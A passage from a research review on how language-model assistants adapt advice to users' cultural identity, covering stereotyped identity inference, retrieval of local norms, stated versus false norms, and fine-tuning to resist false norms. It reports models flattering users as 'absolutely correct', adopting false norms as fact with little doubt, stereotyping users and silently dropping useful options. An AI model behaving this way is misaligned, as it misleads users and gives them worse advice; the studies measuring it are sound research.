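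Once a model had a person's eight answers, adding their true profile reduced its errors on individual predictions by only 3 percent on one survey and 1 percent on the other. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images. Describing a person did not bring any leading model's choices closer to that person's, and examples in the prompt worked just as well without the description. A user who has already said what they prefer may therefore gain little by adding where they are from.

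### When the conversation contradicts the stated identity

A model can also replace the identity a user has stated with one it infers from their interests. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated conversations in which a user introduced themselves, for example as a man, and then asked for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In some conversations, the topics were stereotypically associated with a different group, such as clothing design for a male user. The researchers tested three small open-weight models and trained simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, which group it placed the user in.

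All three models mostly retained the stated identity when the topics were neutral, but did so less well when the topics were stereotyped. For white users and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the classifiers detected the stereotyped group in Gemma 2 9B's activity in 56 to 74 percent of cases and the stated group in only 24 to 39 percent. Llama 3.1 8B retained the stated race better, but the classifiers detected the wrong gender up to 39 percent of the time.

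The effect on replies was smaller. When asked directly what the user's gender or race was, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. It appeared more often when a user asked for something that involved identity, such as a story or a recommendation. In those cases, Gemma's replies mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often, depending on the pair of genders. Users who had stated nothing about themselves could also get a stereotype. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about "my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop.

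This complicates Zhong and colleagues' advice to learn about users from their conversations rather than from labels. A model may also treat the hobbies and favourite foods that users mention as labels. If an Indonesian user talks mostly about baseball and barbecue, the model's answers could drift back towards the American default.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by adjusting the models' internal activity towards the user's stated identity. For every group, the model's most likely guess then matched the stated identity in more than 77 percent of conversations. The method did not work for users who had stated nothing, because adjusting the activity towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and too strong an adjustment produced replies containing only the group's name.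 The three models tested are small and were already dated in 2025, and most of the stereotypes are American.

### Options that the user never sees

Someone predicting a person's survey answers has to commit to one answer, but an assistant helping that person can ask, offer two versions, or do what they said. The equation therefore justifies making a guess near the group average more than it justifies acting on that guess without checking.

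An assistant that bases its advice on a group average may leave out some options. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured such omissions with 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 user profiles. The profiles covered age, gender, education, profession, finances, health, emotions and preferences, but not nationality. For each request, the researchers pooled everything the models had suggested to anyone, about 20 options, and marked which would be useful to each user. They then counted how many of the useful options a model offered with and without the profile.

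GPT-5.4 offered 87.4 percent of the useful options without a user profile and 34.2 percent with one. All 13 models offered fewer useful options when given a profile, and none then offered more than 53 percent. The options they left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health.

A shorter list isn't always worse. Few people want 20 suggestions, and putting the best one first doesn't raise the score. But the score counts only options marked as useful to that particular user, so sensible filtering can't explain the whole loss. A language model marked the options, and human annotators agreed with about 84 percent of its labels.

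The size of the loss is less certain. In a separate analysis of 800 responses, the researchers estimated the effect of a profile on the same measure at 0.055, which would be a loss of about 5 or 6 percentage points if the scale is the same. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 50 points in GPT-5.4.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also had models check, before answering, whether they needed the user's information. This largely stopped most of them from mentioning irrelevant personal details. On a scale where 100 means no such mentions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 16 to 91. The check did much less to restore missing options. With a profile and a memory of past chats, GPT-5.4 mini's share of the useful options offered rose from 39 to 45 percent, compared with 87 percent when it had no personal information. An assistant can stop mentioning that a parent is Indonesian but still leave out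 the plan in which the child opens the gifts at the door, and the parent will find that omission harder to notice than a clumsy remark about Indonesia.

### The same advice as bias and as personalization

Whether a group-based answer is a fault depends partly on who receives it. The best evidence comes from outside national culture, in a study of autistic users, *"Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?"* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 345,000 decisions from six models, which chose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. In some cases, the user had first said that they were autistic.

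Disclosing autism made the advice more cautious. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74 percent of the time with the disclosure and 16 percent without it. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences.

The researchers then showed examples of this advice to 11 autistic adults in the United States, who disagreed about it. Wohn and colleagues sum up the disagreement in a heading, "One user's bias is another user's personalization." When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and said such advice could do real harm, while another thought it made some sense. One welcomed the caution because it might prevent burnout. Some found the same kind of advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

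Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice. They expected the disclosure to affect the answer and would have found an assistant that ignored it dismissive. They objected to an assistant deciding what that effect should be without knowing them. How much the advice changes after a disclosure therefore doesn't by itself prove bias or good treatment.

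The study has limits. Participants found it unrealistic that the models had to pick one of two options, and the researchers chose the examples that participants saw. With eleven participants, the study can show that opinions differ but not how common each opinion is. The models are also no longer current. Still, the people of a whole country would probably disagree at least as widely.

The participants proposed several ways to control how an assistant uses their identity. Two wanted a form or menu where they could enter their own traits, instead of having the assistant infer them. One suggested separate modes, so that the assistant could answer as if speaking to an autistic or a non-autistic person, or consider whether the user wanted to understand themselves better or to get along with others. The same participant said they might disclose autism in a temporary chat, so that it wouldn't affect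 later answers. Another recommended asking each question with and without the disclosure and comparing the replies, which would also restore some of the options that a profile removes.

Several participants preferred to describe the relevant traits or needs rather than give the label. One suggested describing oneself as a logical person who struggles with social situations, without mentioning autism. This takes more effort than writing "I am autistic", and the user has to know which traits matter to the question. The Indonesian parent would write that the child wants to open each gift as it arrives, and the assistant would then have no reason to guess from the family's nationality.

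## Looking up local sources: more correct facts, little gain in cultural fluency

Retrieval can supply local knowledge that stating a country does not, but only if someone has written the custom down and the assistant finds the passage and uses it.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested retrieval from two kinds of source at Google, a purpose-built database and web search. They used small 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B), and all prompts and answers were in English.

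### From a question to a passage

The researchers built the database from four existing collections.

| Collection | What an entry contains | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summary of a Wikipedia article about a culture | 239,376 |
| Cube | Name of a dish, landmark or art form, with its country | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | A practice described on TikTok or Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | A stereotype about a nationality | 6,871 |

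The system first turns every entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, the system removes the instructions around it and finds the five entries closest to it in meaning. The simpler version puts all five into the prompt. The other version first has the model check whether each entry is relevant to the question and useful, and adds only the entries that pass. The model then answers, and may use its own knowledge if the entries don't help.

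The relevance check can remove an entry about the wrong country, but it is less likely to catch a false entry, because the same model that lacks knowledge of the culture does the checking.

For web search, a commercial Google service turns the prompt into a search query, adds text from the pages it finds, and has Gemini write the answer. The researchers could test this only with Gemini because the other two models had no such service at the time.

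### More correct answers about Ethiopia

The first test used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from the BLEnD collection on everyday life in ten countries. On the questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3 percent alone, 62.9 percent with the best database setting and 74.2 percent with search.

One question was about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with the options "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it chose the correct answer, "coffee", which stands for the Ethiopian Coffee football club.

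Some database settings also led to the right answer, although none of the retrieved entries mentioned the club. After the relevance check, the only entry left was about Ethiopian sport in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that this entry led the model to avoid teams from other countries. That was enough here, because the other three teams are South Korean, Iranian and Spanish. If a user asked the same question without a list of options, the model would have to supply the club's name itself.

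Across all ten countries, search significantly improved Gemini's score. The database improved GPT-4o mini's score but not OLMo's. For the three models combined, even the best database setting was not significantly better than no database.

In a second test, NormAd, models judge whether characters in about 2,600 short stories behaved acceptably for the country in question. In one story, Alice brings chocolates to dinner and Bob opens them in front of her. Search again gave Gemini its best results. The database did less well, partly because many entries it supplied matched the country but not the situation, or the situation but not the country. For example, an entry about Indonesian food doesn't help a model decide whether Bob should have waited to open the chocolates. The relevance check reduced this problem only a little.

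### Search and stereotypes

The researchers also tested whether retrieval leads models to stereotype people. A typical question describes a person as "exciting" and asks whether they are Italian, Chinese, Ukrainian or Mongolian. The model can also answer that it is unsure, which is the only correct response. Gemini without retrieval did best of all the combinations tested, but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

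A page that presents a stereotype as fact gives the model an answer when it should have said that it couldn't tell. Su and Cardie saw a similar effect when added passages made clarifying questions rarer. But in its best setting, the database made the three models, taken together, better at avoiding stereotypes, even though it contained thousands of them. This may be because each stereotype entry begins with "One stereotype of", which works as a warning.

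In this test, the model guesses a nationality from a trait. In ordinary use, an assistant that knows a user is Indonesian might make the reverse mistake and guess traits from the nationality. The result is a reason to check for that mistake, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

### Stories that raters scored the same

Most requests to an assistant aren't multiple-choice questions, so the researchers also had Gemini write stories. They turned ten of the test questions into prompts such as "Tell me a story about a group of people eating fruit in Ethiopia", with one version for each of the ten countries. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were from 0 to 4, without knowing which had used retrieval.

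The ratings did not differ significantly between Gemini alone, Gemini with the database and Gemini with search (F = .18, p = .827). If the three methods were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 83 percent of the time. The pattern did not vary significantly from country to country.

The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a moderate benefit, but it could have missed a small one. The result for search is harder to interpret because search sometimes led Gemini to summarise the topic instead of telling a story. Raters gave those replies low scores, which may have hidden some benefit in the other replies.

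Retrieval did change the content of some stories. When asked for a story about people of different ages eating together in Mexico, Gemini named many specific dishes and games when it had either source, and was much more generic without one. But the average rating across all the stories did not rise.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from cultural fluency, which means writing like someone who has lived in that culture. In the birthday party example, the gifts stay wrapped until later. A retrieved sentence can supply that fact, but not how the afternoon usually unfolds, which someone who had been to many such parties would know.

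The story prompts may also have hidden gains in factual knowledge, because a story can omit facts the model lacks. The question about Bob and the chocolates became a request for a story in which a guest "brings a socially acceptable gift". Gemini could satisfy that prompt without mentioning when anyone opened the gift. A party schedule makes that detail harder to leave out.

### Sequences of steps instead of single facts

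A later experiment by Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) did find better stories. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, they had GPT-4o write tens of thousands of if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They linked these statements into sequences that can describe what people do before, during and after an event. Three smaller models then wrote English stories set in China, Egypt and Indonesia with no added material, with one of these sequences, or with five separate facts from an older collection called Mango.

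Two people per country rated the stories from 1 to 10. Sequences raised the rating for cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country, by an average of 1.1 points, while the separate facts raised it by only 0.2. This suggests that part of what Google's raters found lacking was the order of events, which isolated facts don't supply. But two raters per country is very few, and the models differed from Google's, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

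Tonga and colleagues also tested the statements on multiple-choice questions about Indonesian provinces and 13 Arab countries. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 49.3 to 59.6 percent on the Arab questions with statements in Arabic, and from 58.5 to 60.8 percent on the Indonesian questions with statements in Indonesian. Statements in English helped less, raising accuracy to 53.6 percent on the Arab questions and 60.1 percent on the Indonesian ones.

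Qwen's ten-point gain was unusual. Averaged over 12 models, native-language statements added 1.0 point on the Indonesian questions and 0.4 on the Arab ones. Half of the models scored close to chance on the Arab questions with or without help, which lowers the average gain. But two instruction-tuned models got much worse, with Gemma 2 9B falling from 57.3 to 42.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B from 49.3 to 37.2. The Arabic statements described life in Egypt, while the questions covered 13 Arab countries.

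Quality alone also doesn't explain the advantage of native-language text. Raters judged 57 percent of the English statements about Egypt to be specific to the country, but only 13 percent of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o wrote both sets, so neither can contain a custom outside that model's knowledge. This method passes knowledge from a large model to a small one, and adds nothing when both have little knowledge of a culture.

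### When the source contains the answer

Retrieval works very well if the source contains the answer and the system searches in roughly the right place. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, using questions about Latin American subjects such as music, food and crafts. They chose a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that could not answer most of the questions without retrieval.

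They compared ordinary text retrieval with retrieval from a knowledge graph, which stores information as short links between two things, such as a dish and the region it comes from. A language model extracted the links from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. In the full version of the graph method, a trained component also condensed the relevant part of the graph into a form the model could use directly.

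| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60.2% |
| Individual links from the graph, as text | 75.6% |
| Part of the graph, with the trained component | 89.7% |
| Passages from the articles | 93.4% |

Text did better overall because turning an article into links loses information. The graph's score rose to 91.4 percent when the researchers told the extractor what the test questions were about. The graph needed less than a third as much added text per question (875 tokens, or word fragments, instead of 2,814) and scored higher on food (93.0 percent against 87.4). A graph may be worth building when long prompts are expensive, but plain passages were the better choice for accuracy alone.

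These scores are close to the best that retrieval could achieve, because every question came from an article in the source and the system searched only articles on the right subject. Wikipedia may not contain the answer to a real user's question. The articles are also spread unevenly across subjects, with 1,306 on music and 140 on crafts. Poulenard and colleagues note that the coverage reflects what editors write about and leaves out much of what people pass on by word of mouth or by practice.

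A public competition gives a better idea of how well retrieval works when the answer may be missing from the sources. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on new BLEnD questions that local people had answered. The best system for short written answers looked up passages about the region and gave them to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5 percent, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no retrieval.

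Results varied widely by language. The retrieval system scored 56 percent in Basque, compared with 46 percent for GPT-4.1, and 70 percent compared with 53 in Ecuadorian Spanish. But in Singaporean Tamil it scored 51 percent compared with 65, and in Moroccan Arabic both systems got only about a third of the answers right. Because the two systems used different models, these gaps don't measure the effect of retrieval alone. The scoring also required matching words, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong.

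### Why the best sources miss the cultures that need them

Another team in the competition, CultRAG, found that retrieval helped on questions about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes hurt on those about the United Kingdom and the United States. A simple formula with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let u be the model's accuracy without retrieval, a its accuracy with the right passage, f the chance that the system finds that passage, and d the accuracy lost when it adds an unhelpful passage instead. Then:

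Gain = f(a − u) − (1 − f)d

Suppose that a is 0.95 and d is 0.05.

| Culture | Accuracy without retrieval (u) | Chance of finding the right passage (f) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 0.85 | 0.8 | +7 points |
| Well documented | 0.85 | 0.2 | −2 points |
| Barely documented | 0.55 | 0.8 | +31 points |
| Barely documented | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.5 points |

A good source would help the barely documented culture most, because the model's knowledge of it has the most gaps. But the lack of text that causes those gaps usually limits the source too, so the last row is more realistic than the third for many such cultures.

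Google's database covers countries unevenly. About 19 percent of the CultureAtlas entries and 25 percent of the CultureBank entries concern the United States. Cube, which makes up more than two fifths of the database, covers only eight countries. Of these, only the United States was among the ten countries in the BLEnD test, so Cube could do little for questions about Ethiopia or Indonesia. The web is also biased towards Western sources, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that its size makes it more likely to contain the needed fact.

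A larger collection doesn't help if the system ranks its passages badly. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, tried to favour local material by raising a passage's score by 30 percent if it mentions a region. Suppose that a passage about gifts at Javanese parties never uses the word "Indonesia" and scores 0.70. A passage about Indonesian wedding food scores 0.56, and the bonus raises it to 0.73. The wedding food then ranks first, although only the other passage answers the question. (These scores are invented.)

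The system still did worse in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese than in languages with more training text. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues warn that it tends to return irrelevant passages when relevant local ones are scarce, and that the bonus may not work when a question implies a culture without naming it. They give no scores for the same model without retrieval, so it is unclear how much retrieval helped, if at all.

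In nearly all of these tests, the question names the country or the researchers have already narrowed the search. The parent asking for a party schedule doesn't name a country, and no one has narrowed the search, so these results don't show how well retrieval works when the assistant must first work out which country to look up.

### Retrieved norms that made answers worse

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent case of retrieval doing harm. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, requests for advice in which a local norm matters, taken from the SafeWorld and CultureBank collections. For example, a good answer to a question about sunscreen might also mention what clothing people expect in that place. A judging model then counted the replies that contained at least one statement matching the norm on record.

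| What the model received | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three norms retrieved by matching words | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| Three norms retrieved by matching meaning | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Norms written by a model of the same size | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Norms written by a larger model trained for the task | 76.8% | 81.6% |

On CultureBank, retrieved norms cut the score by more than 30 points, likely because the source was so small. It contained 2,016 statements derived from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions, or about five norms per country. Most requests probably had no matching entry, but the system supplied three statements anyway, and the model seems to have written about those instead. Zhang and colleagues included this comparison to check whether access to the training norms could explain their own method's results. It shows that adding text without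 checking whether it fits can lower scores, but it is not a fair test of retrieval from a large library.

On SafeWorld, the score rose by 23 points when a model of the same size first listed the relevant norms, without any outside source. The small model must already have contained many of these norms but failed to use them. Miao and colleagues found the same kind of failure with units of measurement. For such norms, an instruction to think about local customs first may help more than a database.

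Writing the norms down seems to matter more than special training. When two people scored replies to 50 of the SafeWorld requests, 73 percent of the replies matched the norm with help from the trained model, and 75 percent did with help from an untrained model that had seen three examples. However, a model can't list a custom it has never encountered, and because the scores are not broken down by country, they don't show whether the method works for the least documented cultures. A wrong norm can also end up in the answer, since models tend to accept even a false norm when the prompt attributes it to a source.

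### Sources built by the people they describe

People who follow an unwritten custom could write it down. The closest example with measured results concerns the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with its own language. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 10,158 multiple-choice questions, with and without access to about 3,700 entries compiled from reference books, online archives and a Ministry of Education collection.

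On questions that required recalling facts, retrieval raised scores from 69–77 percent to 92–97 percent. On questions labelled "creation", such as designing an exhibition of Hakka heritage, it raised them only from 83–85 percent to about 86. For these questions, the models had to pick the proposal that experts had marked as best, not create one. They could already do that fairly well without knowing much about the Hakka, so the small gain is not clear evidence of Google's split between facts and fluency. The recall scores are also inflated, because the researchers generated the questions from the same material that the models could look up.

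Lee and colleagues call the source "community-authored". Experts in Hakka language and culture reviewed the questions, but the paper describes no process for Hakka communities to decide or correct what the source contains. The paper shows how much a good specialist source can add, but not whether a community-run one would do as well.

*ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India that fills gaps in its source material as they appear. The chatbot answers from a collection that doctors have approved. When the collection has no answer, the chatbot replies that it has no answer and sends the question to several local nurse-midwives. It combines their replies into an answer, and doctors approve what is added to the collection for later users. An assistant could handle customs similarly, by sending the question about gifts to several people in Indonesia instead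 of guessing.

Maintaining such a collection takes considerable work, though. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports that a similar collection developed repetitions and contradictions as it grew. Staff also found it tedious to verify answers that could not be added to the collection, because they would have to do the same work again. The paper suggests giving each expert a separate part of the collection. That might suit customs even better than medicine, because two families can give opposite answers about gifts and both be right. The collection would need to keep both answers and record whose they are, since merging them could describe a custom that neither family follows.

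Some communities may also object to a publicly available source, however accurate it is. *IKTRACE* (2026), a project that identifies Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, responds to priorities set by Inuit partners, who want control over how their communities are portrayed when others record and share their knowledge. Web search offers no such control, since it uses whatever outsiders have published. A community that ran its own source could leave some customs out, and an assistant would then have to ask the user about them.

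## Stating the norm itself: the most effective context and the easiest to get wrong

When no source records a custom, the user can write it into the request: "People put the gifts aside and open them later." Even a model with no information about Indonesia can then get the party schedule right, as long as it treats the sentence as true. In tests, stating a norm improved models' advice more than naming the country did. But models accepted false norms almost as readily as true ones, and the user may have taken the norm from a mistaken web page rather than from someone who has hosted many parties.

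### Judging other people's manners

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 2,633 stories about manners in 75 countries that Google's researchers later used to test retrieval. In one, Michael finishes all his food at a friend's house to show how much he liked the meal. The story is based on Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation, so his behaviour counts as unacceptable. The prompt gives the model either the country alone, the country and a general value (such as appreciation for the host's effort), or the exact rule. The model then judges whether the behaviour is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither", where "neither" is correct if the rule is irrelevant to the story.

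Even when given the exact rule, Mistral 7B judged only 81.8 percent of the stories correctly and Llama 2 70B only 71.3 percent. GPT-4 reached 87.6 percent, but it had also written the stories. Two graduate students judged 95.6 percent of a sample correctly. When given only the country and a value, the best models scored 59 to 63 percent, while students from India, China and South Korea averaged about 92 percent, although they judged only 12 stories per country.

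Those models are now outdated, and part of the gap came from the test. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran a corrected version on newer models. In about three stories out of ten, the right answer is "neither" because the story comes with an unrelated rule from another part of the world. A model given the rule can notice that it doesn't apply, but a model given only a country can't, because its prompt never mentions the rule. The last two columns below leave those stories out, using the paper's accuracy figures for each type of answer.

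| Model | All stories, rule stated | All stories, country only | Stories where the rule applies, rule stated | Same stories, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 65.3% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 55.9% | 97% | 80% |

With those stories removed, stating the rule instead of the country raises Gemini's score by about 3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 17. In most of its errors, Luna accepted a violation as good manners. The flaw may also help explain an odd result in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), where GPT-5 scored 59.2 percent without a country and 53.7 percent with one. A model that isn't told the country has more reason to answer "neither".

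### Giving advice

Judging Michael's manners is easier than telling him what to do. Arif and colleagues tested both skills with CultureLens, a dataset of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. A language model took customs from the Cultural Atlas and wrote a situation for each, with one sentence stating the custom and another stating its opposite. In the scenario behind the birthday party example, the model being tested has to say what the host should do with a wrapped present. The prompt may add the country, the true norm ("Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving") or the false norm that gifts are opened immediately.

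Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. Human annotators agreed with each model about 86 percent of the time and were usually more lenient when they disagreed.

| What the prompt added to the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
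| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Stating both the country and a true norm in the prompt also nearly removed the advantage of English-speaking countries. With neither, advice for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States matched the custom 22 to 26 points more often than advice for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points, and adding the true norm reduced it to between 1 and 3, the smallest gap for any kind of context in the experiment.

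The models did much better when they chose between two written options instead of giving advice. They scored 76 to 87 percent on this task when told only the country. In 17 to 27 percent of scenarios, a model picked the right option but wrote advice that didn't match it. Tests that score a model's verdict, such as NormAd, therefore probably overstate how good its advice would be.

Users who struggle to put a custom into words may find it easier to say what matters to them. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but left out family, which comes first in the documented custom. When the prompt added a sentence about the underlying value, Gemma put visiting family at the top. Across the 3,495 scenarios that had such a sentence, adding it to a prompt that already named the country raised the share of advice matching the custom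 by 8 to 13 points. The sentences sometimes hinted at the custom itself, but the gain was still 7 to 11 points when the sentence and the custom shared no content words.

### Why users may have to say where they are from

Stating a norm on its own worked least well when the norm went against the model's default. For countries outside the English-speaking group, models followed such norms 61 to 67 percent of the time when the prompt didn't name the country, and 88 to 92 percent when it did.

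In Samoa, for example, people point with their chin. When the prompt described this custom without naming the country, Gemma replied that the question was a trick and that people point with their fingers. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma answered that the person would point with their chin. Qwen called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect or even rude when the prompt didn't mention Saudi Arabia, but told the user they were "absolutely correct" when it did. In the CAPRI experiments, naming a country indicated which units to use, whereas these prompts already described the behaviour, and naming the country mainly made the description believable.

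Users in English-speaking countries face this problem less often. Their customs matched the model's default in 64 to 74 percent of scenarios, compared with 38 to 50 percent elsewhere. Users elsewhere may have to say where they are from to have their customs taken seriously, which puts them at risk of being stereotyped.

None of the prompts in Arif and colleagues' experiment present the custom as the user's own, so the experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that models disbelieve about a third of users who describe their own custom without naming the country. "People typically point with their chin" is a general statement, and it is false as a claim about people everywhere. "In my family, we point with our chins" gives a model much less to dispute. The researchers didn't test that wording, which might get most of the benefit without revealing a nationality.

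### False norms

With the false norms, the models gave worse advice than when the prompt contained only the situation. They picked the right one of two options only 29 to 44 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

When the prompt gave only the country, Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt stated the opposite, Llama answered that declining is impolite in Sweden. Between 93 and 98 percent of the answers to prompts with false norms presented their advice as the country's custom. Only 5 to 14 percent of the wrong answers expressed any doubt.

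The high scores with true norms therefore don't show that models understand the customs. When a norm contradicted what Llama or Gemma would otherwise have said, they adopted it about 85 percent of the time if it was true and 74 to 77 percent if it was false. Qwen distinguished better, adopting true norms 85 percent of the time and false ones 49 percent. When the stated norm was false, naming the country lowered the share of answers that kept to the real custom from 28 to 18 percent in Llama and from 26 to 17 percent in Gemma, with almost no change in Qwen.

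It may sometimes be reasonable for a model to follow the stated norm, since a prompt that sets a scene in Indonesia and says gifts are opened immediately could be describing that particular party. Qwen often seemed to interpret the prompt this way. It attributed the norm to the prompt in 12 of 15 closely examined answers, and in 5 it also described the usual practice before accepting the exception. Llama more often restated the false norm as a fact about the country, which is harder to justify.

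### Who is supposed to have said it

The researchers then kept the wording of each false norm the same and changed how the prompt introduced it. The table shows how often the advice still matched the real custom.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| With no source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
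| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Before the country instead of after it | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm came from a guide. Retrieved text usually has similar authority, so models are least likely to catch errors in the text an assistant retrieves. The effect of order is harder to justify, since moving a sentence doesn't change whether it is true.

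Having users express doubt may not be an easy remedy, despite the result in the last row. Qwen gave the right advice 91 percent of the time when the user doubted the false norm, compared with about 75 percent when it was told only the country. The doubt seems to have worked as a clue, because if gifts are opened either at once or later, doubting one answer suggests the other. Doubt could also lead the assistant to reject a true norm, for example if an Indonesian user described a custom correctly but politely added "I may be wrong." The researchers did not test this.

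Larger models react to sources in a similar way on other subjects. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), simulated students asked seven models, including GPT-5.5, for study material about false statements adapted from exam questions. The models objected less often when the student credited the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. They relied more on indirect corrections in Hindi and Yoruba than in English.

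Many readers miss the corrections that models do make. In the same study, English speakers rated a false statement as inaccurate only 47 percent of the time after reading a reply that explicitly refuted it, and 29 percent of the time after reading one that corrected it indirectly. The replies averaged 47 lines, and two or three of those lines contained the correction.

### The right answer was still available

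A model could follow a false norm because it never learned the real one, or because the false norm overrides what it learned. To distinguish the two, Arif and colleagues used attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words in the prompt as it writes. They switched it off for the words of the norm alone, so the sentence stayed in the prompt but could not influence the answer directly. They tested 400 scenarios, sorted by whether the model had given the right advice when told only the country.

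| Advice matching the real custom, with a false norm in the prompt | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew the custom, norm readable | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Model knew the custom, norm blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Model did not know the custom, norm readable | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Model did not know the custom, norm blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the false norm usually restored the right answer when the model knew the custom, but there was little to restore when it didn't. Qwen's design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, but erasing the norm early in its processing raised its score from 53 to 93 percent on customs it knew.

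This is not very surprising, because a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned, and hiding a sentence from the answer is close to deleting it. Where the norm takes effect is more informative. Language models process text in a series of layers, and blocking the norm in just 4 of Llama's 32 layers or 6 of Gemma's 48 had about three quarters or more of the full effect. Erasing norms at different depths showed that true and false ones enter the answer at about the same point. The models appear to use whatever the prompt says about a custom, with little checking against what they have learned.

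More cultural knowledge would not fix this by itself. Training the models on correct answers to prompts that named only the country improved their advice for those prompts by 5 to 12 points. But it also made them even more likely to follow a false norm. When the prompt contained one, only 4 to 15 percent of their advice matched the real custom.

### Training models to resist

The researchers next added training examples in which the prompt stated a false norm and the answer corrected it. They also included examples with true norms so that the model would not learn to reject every stated norm.

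| Test, before → after training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| False norm: advice matches the real custom | 17.3 → 85.4% | 16.8 → 87.6% | 40.8 → 92.4% |
| True norm: advice matches the custom | 93.3 → 86.9% | 93.5 → 88.5% | 95.2 → 90.0% |
| Personal request: advice does what the person asked | 74.9 → 25.6% | 83.7 → 36.0% | 84.1 → 21.0% |

The models resisted false norms just as well for eight countries left out of the training, including Indonesia and Ethiopia. The training lowered scores for true norms by 5 to 7 points.

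The training did far more harm to how the models handled personal requests. The researchers rewrote false norms as wishes, such as a Japanese host asking a guest to keep their shoes on this evening. Such a request makes no claim about Japan, and it is considerate to respect it. Before training, the models did so in at least three quarters of cases. Afterwards, they mostly advised following the custom instead. A model trained this way would probably tell the Indonesian parent to put the gifts aside, even though the child is waiting at the door to open them.

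Adding examples of requests to the training data fixed this. The researchers tried it only on Llama, which then did what the person asked in all 500 test cases and nearly always mentioned the usual custom as well. Llama still resisted more than 82 percent of false norms when the prompt named the country, but when it didn't, resistance fell from 80 to 67 percent. All the requests were sincere and had a similar form, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone phrased a false claim as a request.

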